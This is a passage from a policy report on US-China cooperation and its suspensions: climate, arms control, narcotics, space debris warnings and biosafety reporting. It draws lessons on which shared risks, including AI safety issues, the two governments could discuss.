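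So the median of 18 months doesn't predict how long China would stay away next time. The table also can't show whether a concession shortens a suspension, because only the narcotics work resumed with a known concession, and it resumed at about the same time as everything else.

China did not get what it wanted on Taiwan, the subject of the quarrel. At Woodside, Xi tried to get Biden to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence, rather than merely not supporting it, according to *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (Gupta, 2024). Biden did not agree, and the contacts resumed anyway. A penalty can still succeed without winning a concession if it makes the next American politician hesitate to visit Taiwan, but that effect is very hard to observe.

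### Climate: the oasis and the desert

Climate was the most active of the eight channels and the one Americans most hoped to keep separate from other disputes. In July 2021 Jonathan Pershing, senior adviser to the US climate envoy John Kerry, told lawmakers that climate and human rights were things "we can separate out". He was explaining why the climate talks had avoided reports of forced labour in China's solar industry, according to CNN (2021).

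Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, rejected this on 1 September, speaking by video to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for negotiations. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He said the ball was in the American court and told Washington to respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines", political demands that China had already presented. According to the same summary, Kerry replied that climate cooperation could create opportunities to deal with the relationship's difficulties, which is nearly the reverse of Wang's argument.

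Wang's remark could have been a threat or a forecast. The lists make it look more like a bargaining position, which is how Shi describes it in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post commentary. According to Shi, Beijing saw climate as part of a grand bargain, while the Biden administration refused to make concessions in exchange for climate progress and Kerry had no authority over other issues. But two months later, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, China agreed to a joint declaration with the United States. The declaration covered methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and promised a working group on climate action in the 2020s.

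China suspended the talks nine months after Glasgow. Kerry told the energy and environment outlet E&E News that the decision was "disappointing and misguided" and "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University told the outlet that China had been looking for things that "would actually sting". John Podesta, a climate adviser to President Obama, guessed that technical discussions on methane might continue quietly, because the dialogue existed to serve each country's interest.

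Gupta, an analyst at the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, dates the restart of climate talks to Kerry's visit to Beijing in July 2023, and describes the talks as at a standstill that spring. One could argue for an earlier date, because Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022 and the envoys had some contact around then, but the standstill in spring means that whatever began in Bali did not get far.

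The main agreement, the Sunnylands Statement, came that November, shortly before Woodside. In it, the two governments committed to deeper cooperation on methane and revived the working group promised in Glasgow. By the end of 2024 the group had met twice, and the two countries had jointly hosted a summit on methane and similar gases at the UN climate conference in Baku.

This history supports part of the American complaint. China stopped work that it said served both countries, for a reason unrelated to climate, and the working group lost much of two years. The history gives much less support to the idea that China trades cooperation for concessions. Wang had set a political condition in 2021, Washington declined to meet it, and climate talks resumed before any other item on the list, with no known concession. This may be because China has its own interest in the subject, or because climate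 was an easy place to start once both presidents wanted a summit.

### The arms control talks of July 2024

China and the United States held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China would "hold off" on a new round. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which the ministry said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks, as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported. The State Department called the decision "unfortunate", according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*.

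This looks like August 2022, when China also halted talks on a shared danger over Taiwan, but the evidence for leverage is weaker. Pelosi's visit was a single event, whereas American arms sales to Taiwan had continued steadily throughout Biden's term, including in the months when China agreed to the first round. The sales therefore do not explain well why China stopped in July. There was also less cooperation to lose. According to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024), China was turning down an American offer of further talks, and no second round had yet taken place.

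Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that Chinese leaders may have had other reasons for suspending the talks, and points to the disappointing results of earlier talks between the two countries' experts. Gupta more bluntly calls the arms sales an excuse. China's nuclear arsenal was growing quickly, and its officials had little to gain from discussing limits on it or explaining it to the Americans. On this reading, China used the arms sales to justify leaving talks it had never much wanted, rather than giving up talks it valued to press Washington over Taiwan.

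Other contacts continued. The theatre commanders spoke in September, and the defence policy talks took place again that month. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed in November, four months after the suspension. A government that has suspended official talks on a subject may still agree to something on that subject, especially if its leader can announce it. AI negotiators should therefore not assume that a suspended dialogue rules out agreement.

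### Hostages and political trust

Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, gave the complaint its best-known wording the day after the eight measures. "We should not hold hostage cooperation on matters of global concern," he said, adding that other countries were right to expect the two governments to keep working on them (VOA, 2022). At a news conference, he also worried about the military channels, which he called "vital for avoiding miscommunication" (Interaksyon, *Blinken chides China's 'irresponsible' cut in U.S. communication channels*).

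The hostage metaphor was already in use in 2010, when China broke off military contacts for about a year over an arms sale to Taiwan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that security issues had been "held hostage" only in the military field, according to The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. By 2022 China had extended the practice to climate, drugs and crime, so people who had never worked on defence began to make the same complaint.

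Blinken and Kerry objected mainly that the quarrel would hurt countries with no part in it. Other American critics worry about whether China is a reliable partner. Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* argues that China makes its help with law enforcement depend on its geostrategic relationships and uses that help as leverage for other purposes. If so, cooperation will be good only while relations are good, and American officials cannot rely on it when they plan.

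In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington make the strongest accusation, that China "weaponizes international cooperation on public goods". Public goods are those from which nobody can easily be excluded, such as public health and a stable climate. Their evidence includes the theft of reactor designs from the American company Westinghouse during a nuclear partnership, China's refusal to share information early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and new coal plants built despite climate pledges. They predicted that Beijing would trade cooperation on AI safety for looser controls on technology.

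Most of these examples are about theft and broken promises. They may justify limiting what American officials share, but they are poor evidence that China suspends cooperation to win concessions on other issues. A government can steal designs while attending every meeting, or walk out over Taiwan after keeping its earlier promises.

The Chinese reply is that cooperation depends on political trust, and that Pelosi's visit broke it. Jing Quan, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the visit had a severe impact on "the political foundation" of relations (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*). An unnamed climate expert told the state newspaper China Daily that trust was a "fundamental premise" for cooperation, and that it was unimaginable for two nations to go on cooperating once they had become enemies. He also rejected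 Kerry's charge that China was punishing the world, saying that China was still taking part in multilateral climate talks and would keep to its domestic targets (Hou, 2022, *China suspends climate talks with US*).

China suspended climate talks with one government, the United States, but did not abandon its climate policy, so Kerry's remark about the developing world was probably an exaggeration. This makes the suspension look even more like a signal to Washington, since China could send it without giving up much on climate.

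The argument that a breach of trust made cooperation impossible does not explain why China kept its economic and trade talks with the United States, where it hoped that Biden would lift Trump's tariffs. Military safety meetings don't require much trust either. Officers hold them because their ships and aircraft meet at close quarters and neither side is sure what the other will do. Zhang Jianyu, who runs a Chinese institute on green development and defended the measures, came close to conceding that Beijing had chosen its targets. He said the inclusion of climate showed that the government considered it one of the "cornerstones" of cooperation (Hou, 2022, *Suspension of climate change dialogue seen as nation's understandable reaction*).

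A more modest version of the Chinese argument holds up. Xi faced a party congress that autumn and an angry public, so Chinese officials would have found it difficult to meet amiably with Americans in the same week, whatever they thought about methane. That explains a pause of some weeks or months, but not a published list.

### Four signs, and how far to trust them

Joint work between rivals is often slow and contentious even when neither side is using it as leverage. In 2023 and 2024, for example, Washington extended the 1979 US-China Science and Technology Agreement for only six months at a time while the two sides argued about the safety of visiting scientists, access to data and the theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials had their own grievances, including the poaching of their scientists. All these disputes concerned the research itself, so a better agreement on research could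 settle them.

Timing is usually the first sign that a government is refusing to talk for reasons unrelated to the talks themselves. In August 2022, China's foreign ministry suspended climate talks three days after Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, and it cited her visit as the cause. When a government gives an old grievance as the reason for a new refusal, as China did with arms control, something else may have changed. Timing alone doesn't show whether the government acted out of anger or calculation, or whether the talks were working beforehand.

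An explicit demand in exchange for cooperation is stronger evidence of leverage. China's announcement of August 2022 did not specify what the United States would have to do to get the talks back. Chinese officials often prefer a vague formula. When the White House drug policy director visited in June 2024, Minister of Public Security Wang Xiaohong urged the United States to "effectively address the concerns of the Chinese side" without naming them, according to The Star's *China-US meeting agrees to scientist exchanges* (2024). An American negotiator who hears this should ask, in private, what exactly would help. A specific request on another subject suggests that cooperation is being used as leverage. An answer about respect and atmosphere may only mean that the official has no instructions.

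Another sign is which contacts a government chooses to suspend. The Diplomat observed that China cut contacts on the Biden administration's top priorities and spared trade, arguably a top priority of its own. This is the hardest of the four signs to explain as anger or lost trust, since neither would lead to such a selective cut. Because China spared trade, having economic negotiators run the present AI dialogue may protect it from the next crisis over Taiwan, for as long as China wants something from the trade talks.

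The last sign is that cooperation resumes quickly once the other side makes a concession. In narcotics, the clearest example, the United States lifted its sanctions on the police forensic institute after Woodside, and by 22 December 2023 the two countries' drug authorities were gradually resuming regular contact, according to *Drug-fighting talks with US resume gradually* (Wang, 2023). The military talks are a counterexample, because they resumed in January 2024 even though Washington "did not lift the sanctions" that had been a sore point in defence relations, as Macau Daily Times noted. For most of the eight measures, there was no visible concession, and cooperation resumed after relations had generally improved.

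By these signs, China was deliberately using cooperation to punish the United States in August 2022, and there was an actual exchange only over narcotics. An American official can bargain with or refuse a government that demands something in return for cooperation. Punishment with no stated demand may have to run its course, and offering concessions to end it early could teach the other side to attach a demand next time.

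### Washington under the same test

American governments have also cut exchanges for reasons unrelated to them. In July 2020 President Trump ordered an end to the Fulbright academic exchange with China and Hong Kong in response to Beijing's tightening control over Hong Kong, in which the scholars had no part. The timing and stated reason match the pattern of August 2022, and the order was as much a punishment as anything on China's list, though academic exchange does not address a shared danger as cooperation on epidemics does. Congress has barred most cooperation between NASA and China since 2011.

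Blinken's postponement of a trip to Beijing in February 2023, after the balloon appeared over the United States, is a milder case. It looks like ordinary friction, because he was due to discuss the whole relationship, which made the balloon relevant to the talks, and he went four months later without first asking for a concession. In AI, Washington has more often kept China out of cooperation than withdrawn from it. Gupta writes that, around the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, the United States made sure that Chinese companies had no part in the testing of frontier models at the new American and British safety institutes. The United States had a security reason for excluding them, but China would find it easier to accept if American officials did not also describe safety as common ground.

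The United States has stated its terms most plainly on deportation. In May 2026, days before Trump travelled to Beijing, a senior US official told Reuters that China had taken back about 3,000 people in early 2025 and then slowed down. Unless that changed, the official said, the United States might demand larger cash bonds from Chinese visa applicants, refuse more visas and turn more travellers away at the border. Reuters' *US prepared for visa sanctions on China over migrants issue, official says* (2026) also cites American law enforcement officials who say that China at times tries to link deportations to its requests for the return of economic and political fugitives.

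Each government was therefore accused of making one kind of cross-border movement depend on another. The American threat meets the test of stated terms better than anything in China's announcement of August 2022, and the official acknowledged that it would fall on law-abiding travellers. American law expressly allows visa sanctions against countries that refuse deportees, so the linkage is open and predictable, but it is still linkage. China's motives are harder to judge. American officials since the Obama years have been unable to tell whether China delays travel documents to gain leverage or because it does not want the people back, and Beijing says that checking nationality takes time.

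Two months later Wang Xiaohong received Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, in Beijing, and they agreed to deepen cooperation on law enforcement. The meeting followed two recent handovers of fugitives between the countries, which have no extradition treaty, according to Reuters' *China's top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). The handovers could be a deal in which each side gave the other some of the people it wanted, or they could equally be what police forces do when their presidents are on good terms. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the deportation flights picked up again, and what Washington had promised by then.

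## Choosing a risk that both sides run: the record on space debris

Space debris was one of the common concerns that Drexel said China subordinates to its rivalry with the United States. It should be an easy subject for cooperation, because debris threatens every country's satellites, including those of the country that left it in orbit. Yet for years China mostly did not answer American warnings of possible collisions. That began to change only recently, and the reasons bear on which AI risks the two governments should discuss first.

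### Why one country's debris endangers the other

Debris in low orbit travels at almost 8 km per second, and more than a million pieces are larger than one centimetre, according to Xinhua's *China starts building commercial space debris monitoring constellation* (2026). Two objects whose orbits cross at right angles collide at about 11 km per second. At that speed, a 1.4-gram aluminium ball one centimetre across has about as much energy as a small car travelling at 40 km/h.

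When a satellite breaks up, its fragments leave at slightly different speeds, so they take different times to circle the Earth and spread along the whole orbit within days. Over months and years, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns their orbits by different amounts, until they form a shell around the planet. Air resistance eventually brings them down, which takes a year or two from about 400 km up but many decades from above 800 km.

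Each collision also makes further collisions more likely because it adds fragments. Doubling the number of objects at one height roughly quadruples the expected collisions, since the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number of objects. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais calculated that collisions could eventually produce debris faster than atmospheric drag removes it, even if the number of satellites stopped growing.

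American and Chinese satellites share the most crowded altitudes. In December 2025, Jiemian's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* reported that more than 13,000 satellites were in orbit, nearly 72% of them belonging to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. SpaceX said its satellites had made about 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of that year. If companies launch everything they plan, the two countries could own about 85% of the satellites in the world's large low-orbit networks. The United States still has much more to lose in orbit, but China's share of the risk is growing, and China also has a crewed space station there.

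### Tests, falling rockets and the pledge China rejected

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. The table compares this test with three others. The debris counts come from the US military's catalogue, which leaves out pieces too small to track, generally those under 10 cm.

| Test | Height | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
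| United States, 1985 | About 530 km | 285 | All had fallen by 2004 |
| China, 2007 | About 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most are still in orbit |
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | All fell within two years |
| Russia, 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |

The United States shot down a failed satellite in 2008. The American government said the aim was to destroy the satellite's toxic fuel, but the shot also demonstrated a weapon. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to take shelter. By 2016 the US Air Force had sent Beijing thousands of alerts that debris from China's own 2007 test was approaching Chinese satellites, according to *US, China Will Meet This Year to Talk Space Debris*.

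China and the United States bear less of the risk from falling rockets. On four flights between 2020 and 2022, China let the core stage of its Long March 5B rocket, which weighs about 20 tonnes, fall to Earth without control. Pieces landed in villages in Ivory Coast in 2020, and Spain briefly closed part of its airspace in November 2022. China's Foreign Ministry said the chance of damage was extremely low. That was true for any one country, and most of the people under the rocket's path were neither Chinese nor American. The falls were hazardous, but Beijing had little self-interested reason to change the rocket.

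In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. That December the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it because they preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space, which the United States had long rejected. The American pledge covered only one kind of test, and the United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite, so Chinese officials could reasonably think it was giving up little. But China had also shown that it could hit a satellite, in 2007, and would have given up little more by making the same pledge.

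Weeden (2023), a space security specialist, told a congressional commission that the pledge deserved support from both parties. He also warned that excluding China from talks about space rules would probably make it more hostile to the existing ones.

### A decade of warnings

National space agencies formed a joint debris committee in 1993, and China joined it in 1995. The committee's 2002 guidelines ask operators to avoid deliberate break-ups, use up leftover fuel that could explode, and get dead satellites and rocket stages out of low orbit within 25 years. The guidelines are voluntary, and China carried out its 2007 anti-satellite test even though its representatives had helped to write them.

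The US military predicts close approaches between objects in orbit and warns the satellites' operators. At first, only warnings to China and Russia had to go through the State Department and the other country's foreign ministry, according to Defense News' *China US space relations see small but important step* (2014). General John Hyten, who led the Air Force's space command, said this sometimes took too long. In late 2014 China asked to receive the warnings directly from the American military. War on the Rocks' *Renew Space Dialogue with China* reports that Washington once had only a Chinese fax number. The two governments agreed to use email in 2014 and a direct link for collision data in 2015.

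US and Chinese officials then began regular talks. At the first Civil Space Dialogue, in Beijing on 28 September 2015, they discussed debris and ways to avoid collisions, SpaceNews reported. They met again in Washington in October 2016, and discussed military questions twice that year in a separate Space Security Exchange. According to the agreed summary in Space Foundation's *The View From Here* (2016), the two sides planned an expert workshop on debris and collisions. But both series of talks stopped after 2017.

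The Wolf Amendment made such talks harder. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who worried about espionage and human rights in China, had it added to NASA's budget in 2011, and Congress has kept renewing it. The version for the 2026 budget, in the Congressional Record (2026), bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or Chinese-owned companies. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors. It can make exceptions without the approval of Congress or the FBI, though people often say it needs both. To do so, NASA must consult the FBI, certify that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data and will not knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses, and notify Congress 30 days beforehand.

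Thirty days is too long to wait before sending a collision warning, which is useful for only a few days. Warnings still reached China because the amendment covers neither the military, which sends most of them, nor the State Department, which ran the talks. NASA can also attend multilateral meetings, such as those of the debris committee. It also wrote to its Chinese counterpart about NASA's satellites, which it could do under a certification made in advance or on the view that a warning alone did not count as coordination.

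Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, called these contacts "extremely crude" and blamed political and legal obstacles. NASA would write that it expected a close approach, ask the Chinese not to maneuver, and then move its own satellite. Often nobody replied, and NASA could not tell whether anyone had read the message. Werner (2025), in *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*, reports that both satellites once moved at the same time and missed each other by luck.

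American officials had the same trouble with the Beijing institute that receives the military's warnings. The institute belongs to the Chinese armed forces and rarely if ever answered, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

In December 2021 China made its own complaint to the UN, saying that its space station, with astronauts aboard, had moved in July and October to avoid Starlink satellites. It said one of the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously, so Chinese controllers could not predict its path. The United States replied that neither satellite had come close enough to endanger the station, and that China had not used the contacts available for such emergencies. The Space Review reported that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell had confirmed the encounters from public orbital data, but this does not settle who was right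 about the danger. The Carnegie Endowment points out that two analysts can agree that objects will pass close to each other and disagree about how great the risk is.

China's silence looks less like an attempt at leverage than a sign that Chinese officials did not think they had permission to reply. Ian Christensen of the Secure World Foundation, an American space safety group, told Breaking Defense that Chinese participants in past talks had felt a stronger need for a government policy allowing direct contact. The silence lasted through good and bad years, and there is no sign that Beijing asked for anything in return for answering. Collision warnings were also not on the August 2022 list, although debris would have suited a government looking for shared problems to drop.

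### October 2025 and what followed

On 1 October 2025 China's space agency warned NASA about a possible collision between their satellites. It told NASA to "hold still and we'll do the maneuver", Drew told a conference in Sydney the next day. He said the agency had never contacted NASA in this way before. Beijing had already approached the US government about space, however. In 2024 General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said Beijing had been in touch about two matters in the previous six months, according to the South China Morning Post's *US general confirms China has reached out to discuss space safety*.

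Chinese companies had also begun to contact SpaceX and OneWeb, a European satellite operator. Drew took this as "a coordinated signal coming from someone in China" that such contacts were now allowed.

Five weeks later, debris probably hit a Chinese crew's spaceship. China Daily's *Debris-hit spacecraft returns after 270 days in orbit* reports that three astronauts saw cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20 on 4 November, the day before they were due to return in it from the Chinese space station. Mission control judged the capsule unsafe. The crew came home nine days late in the ship that had brought their replacements, which left the replacements without a safe ship until China launched another. SpacePolicyOnline's *Repaired Shenzhou-20 Returns to Earth Empty* (2026) reported that Shenzhou-20 landed without a crew on 19 January 2026. A crack had gone through the outermost of the window's three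 layers. Investigators suspected debris, but a natural particle could also have caused it, and nobody has traced the object to a country.

The new contacts did not prevent other close calls. In December 2025 Michael Nicolls of SpaceX complained that a satellite just launched by a Chinese rocket had passed close to a Starlink satellite, apparently without coordination. The launch company, CAS Space, replied the same day that its part of the mission had ended almost 48 hours before the encounter, but it promised to work with satellite operators. It also called for "re-establishing collaborations" between the two countries' commercial space industries, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites*. Nicolls thanked the company for responding. In 2021 a similar dispute had gone to the UN months after the event.

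In February 2026 a UN expert group on sharing tracking data met in person for the first time, and its results are due in 2028. American officials told Breaking Defense that China topped the list of countries they hoped to draw in. That month Aarti Holla-Maini, the head of the UN's space office, said an American operator had turned to her office after a Chinese one ignored repeated messages, and the Chinese satellite moved once the UN stepped in, according to SpaceNews' *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination*. By her account, this happened in the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, so it is more evidence of the old problem than of a failure of the new contacts.

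In July 2026 a Chinese company launched the first of 120 planned satellites for monitoring debris. As China builds its own network, it will need American warnings less and will have more data to offer in return.

Military competition in space has meanwhile become much more open. The United States disclosed in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit. In late October a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile in flight, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is not known whether the projectile hit. Two people familiar with the test had said in The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) that it left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft. China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the test.

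### Diplomacy or a growing stake

Diplomats can point to progress well before 2025. Frank Rose, who handled arms control at the State Department, went to China seven times in the 18 months before autumn 2016. He said that discussions of debris would have been nearly impossible five years earlier, and that China now took the problem "very seriously". State Department officials were encouraged that China's recent anti-satellite tests had not created debris. But China had already tested anti-satellite technology in 2013, before those trips, without creating another debris cloud like the one in 2007. The trips may have strengthened a habit that China had adopted for other reasons, such as foreign criticism after 2007 and the danger to its own satellites.

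A later episode is better evidence for diplomacy. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023 and discussed "space commerce" with He Lifeng, who now leads China's side of the AI talks. SpaceNews reported that this led to a meeting between American and Chinese officials on space traffic that October. China's two approaches to Space Command came within about six months of that meeting. The Woodside summit also took place in that period, and relations were improving generally, so the meeting may not have prompted the approaches.

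In 2025 American agencies also agreed to use the military institute in Beijing as their main contact, because messages from several US offices had confused the Chinese. That August they explained to American companies when and how to write to the institute. China's message to NASA came less than two months later.

China's satellite launches suggest that it had a growing stake in limiting debris. In August 2024 it launched the first satellites of Qianfan, a planned network of 15,000, and another Chinese network is meant to have 13,000. Debris had already damaged the solar panels of its space station, which astronauts repaired in 2024. Chinese companies contacted foreign operators just as their own networks were beginning to grow, whereas the official space dialogues had been inactive for years. The Shenzhou-20 accident came after the October message and so cannot have prompted it, but the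 accident may have made Beijing keener to continue.

The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports that people at the Sydney conference saw the change but were unsure whether China had become sincerely interested in keeping space usable or simply had more to lose. The distinction matters less to a negotiator than it seems, because a government that cooperates out of fear for its own satellites is probably more reliable than one that cooperates to be agreeable.

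China's growing stake probably explains most of the timing. China had a direct link for ten years but made little use of it until it stood to lose a lot itself. Diplomacy had still helped, because the Chinese knew where to write when they decided to. The two causes also took different amounts of time to have an effect, so anyone judging the 2015 talks by their results in 2020 would have called them a failure.

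However, China's growing stake in space has not improved its conduct everywhere. As it builds its satellite networks, it has left more rocket stages in orbits where they will remain for more than 25 years, and some have broken apart. These stages threaten Chinese satellites too, but there is less incentive to deal with them than with an imminent collision, which would destroy a satellite with a known owner. An abandoned stage adds a little to everyone's risk for decades, while bringing it down uses its owner's fuel now, so two countries can share a danger and still have little reason to act on it.

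### What carries over to AI

AI safety negotiators can judge any proposed subject the same way, by asking what each country would lose, how soon, and whether it would know the cause. Loss of control of AI currently does poorly on this test. It could harm both countries severely, but many officials expect the harm to come later, if at all, while their own companies bear the cost of caution today.

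Orbit is also much easier to watch than a computer system. McDowell could check China's complaint about Starlink without either government's help. After reports of the October 2026 weapon test, outsiders found that the satellite's path had lined up with a reported missile launch on 31 October, though nobody has confirmed a connection, according to *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026). But outsiders can track a satellite and still not know what it is doing. The public learned of the test only a month later, from anonymous sources. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had tried to mask the test by launching another missile at the same time, according to *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

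An AI model's failure may leave nothing for outsiders to see. A company can restrict access, fix the fault and say nothing, and its own government may never find out. The two governments would therefore depend on what companies and officials choose to report, so concealed accidents are a much larger problem for AI than for orbital debris.

A warning about AI can also reveal more than a warning about a satellite collision. If the United States tells China that two satellites may collide, China learns roughly how well American radars work, which it largely knows already. A warning that a model has escaped its controls could reveal what the model can do and where the company's defences are weak. It is also less obvious how the other government should respond than it is in orbit, where one satellite moves and the other stays on course.

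Security holes in open-source software are the AI subject now under discussion that most resembles debris. Companies and government offices in both countries run the same code, an attacker with a capable model could exploit a hole within days, and anyone can check whether a repair has been published. The former US officials whom Kimmel surveyed also gave this subject better than even odds of progress. But intelligence agencies in both countries collect such holes to use against each other, so either government might prefer to leave one unrepaired. Neither has a similar reason to withhold a warning about debris heading for the other's satellite.

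## Getting accidents reported: the record on biosafety

Epidemics are a better guide than debris to how governments treat an accident they could keep quiet. Foreign officials cannot see into the hospitals that treat the first patients with a new disease, and the disease may spread for weeks before it appears abroad. China and the United States did most of their work to shorten that delay in the decade after 2003, but had let much of it lapse before Covid-19 appeared.

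### What a government gives up by reporting

Biosafety cooperation calls for four things from a government, including early notice of outbreaks. Since 2007 the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. A country that does so may immediately lose trade and tourism. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

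Governments also need to share virus samples, which laboratories use to develop vaccines and tests. The country that supplies a sample may then be unable to afford the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on rules that give countries something in return for flu samples.

Common laboratory standards are expensive. Biosafety levels run from 1, for harmless organisms, to 4, for the most dangerous, and each step up costs more and slows research. Foreign inspectors may also see work that a government wants to keep secret.

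Openness about accidents is probably the hardest of the four, because it means admitting fault. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to anthrax that a laboratory had failed to kill. It announced the mistake within days and published an investigation a month later. Its director then had to explain himself to Congress.

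In each case the reporting country bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others.

### SARS and the Beijing laboratory

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. WHO did not hear of the outbreak until February 2003. SARS infected more than 8,000 people in about 30 countries and territories and killed 774 of them.

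In early April 2003 China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, was still saying SARS was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a doctor at a military hospital in Beijing, told journalists that the capital had far more patients than the ministry admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count about ninefold. Zhang was part of the central government, so the concealment was not only the work of local officials. But China's leaders had shown that they would punish concealment once it became public.

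SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in the spring of 2004. A 26-year-old researcher at the National Institute of Virology fell ill that March, and her mother, who had cared for her, died, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. WHO linked nine cases to the institute. Fleck reports in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* that the outbreak began with two graduate students who worked at the institute.

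Jia reports that the authorities disclosed the escape only on 22 April, weeks after the researcher fell ill. The delay may not have been deliberate, since doctors can mistake SARS for ordinary pneumonia. Once the authorities knew, they acted fast, closing the institute the next day and quarantining most of its staff. Chinese investigators' samples went to a WHO laboratory in Hong Kong, as WHO reported that May.

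A joint investigation found that the most likely source of China's SARS outbreak was virus that staff had treated to make it harmless and then used in an ordinary laboratory. WHO wanted more research on whether the treatment worked and said it could not fully rule out other causes, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*.

China let outsiders help investigate a state laboratory and publish an embarrassing finding. No later case in this record went as well. However, the outbreak was small and obviously connected to the laboratory, so admitting the connection did China relatively little harm.

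The government also punished several officials. Wu Yi, the vice-premier and health minister, said this showed China's determination to strengthen public health. But it may also have discouraged reporting. In 2003 officials had lost their jobs for mishandling and hiding an epidemic, while in 2004 the punishments followed an accident. A laboratory director who expects to lose his job over an accident even if he reports it has less reason to report it.

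### Working side by side, and then less so

After SARS, the US CDC expanded its work in Beijing, and an American epidemiologist worked inside China's disease-control agency and helped train investigators. In 2005 the two countries' health ministries began a joint programme on new infectious diseases.

In March 2013 Chinese doctors found the first human cases of H7N9, a bird flu that would kill about two in five people with confirmed infections. China notified WHO on 31 March and published the virus's genetic sequences, and a sample reached the CDC within two weeks.

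By 2018 this had changed. *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported that the Chinese government had kept newer H7N9 samples from the United States for over a year, despite persistent requests. Such exchanges had mostly been routine under WHO rules. Fierce Pharma's *China has withheld samples of deadly avian influenza strain from U.S. researchers* suggested that the trade war might be the cause. But if the samples were more than a year late in August 2018, the delay began by the summer of 2017, before the main American tariffs on Chinese goods, so the trade war may have prolonged the delay but can't have started it.

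There is also no sign that Beijing asked for anything in return for the H7N9 samples. China did fail to share them, but this is weak evidence of leverage when judged by the signs that identified the August 2022 suspensions as leverage. The cause could have been slow export permits or the samples' commercial value.

Meanwhile, the United States was withdrawing its own staff. The Business Standard's *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reported that the CDC's staff in China fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14 before the pandemic. Linda Quick, the epidemiologist working inside the Chinese agency, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect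 Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020) adds that she left amid a bitter trade dispute.

The cuts became an issue in the 2020 election, when Joe Biden said that Trump had left only four CDC staff in China. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) found that more than four had remained, but that no American staff were left to counter a threat like the new coronavirus.

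Nobody can know whether Quick would have heard about the first patients in Wuhan. Her Chinese colleagues may have learned of them late themselves. But she would have known whom to call, including some who had trained in her programme. Washington gave up that contact even though China had not suspended anything.

### What China shared about Covid-19, and what it refused

WHO's China office learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. A small WHO team visited the city three weeks later, and in February 2020 a joint mission of 25 Chinese and foreign experts, some from the United States, toured several cities. A second joint mission, in early 2021, looked for the origin of the virus.

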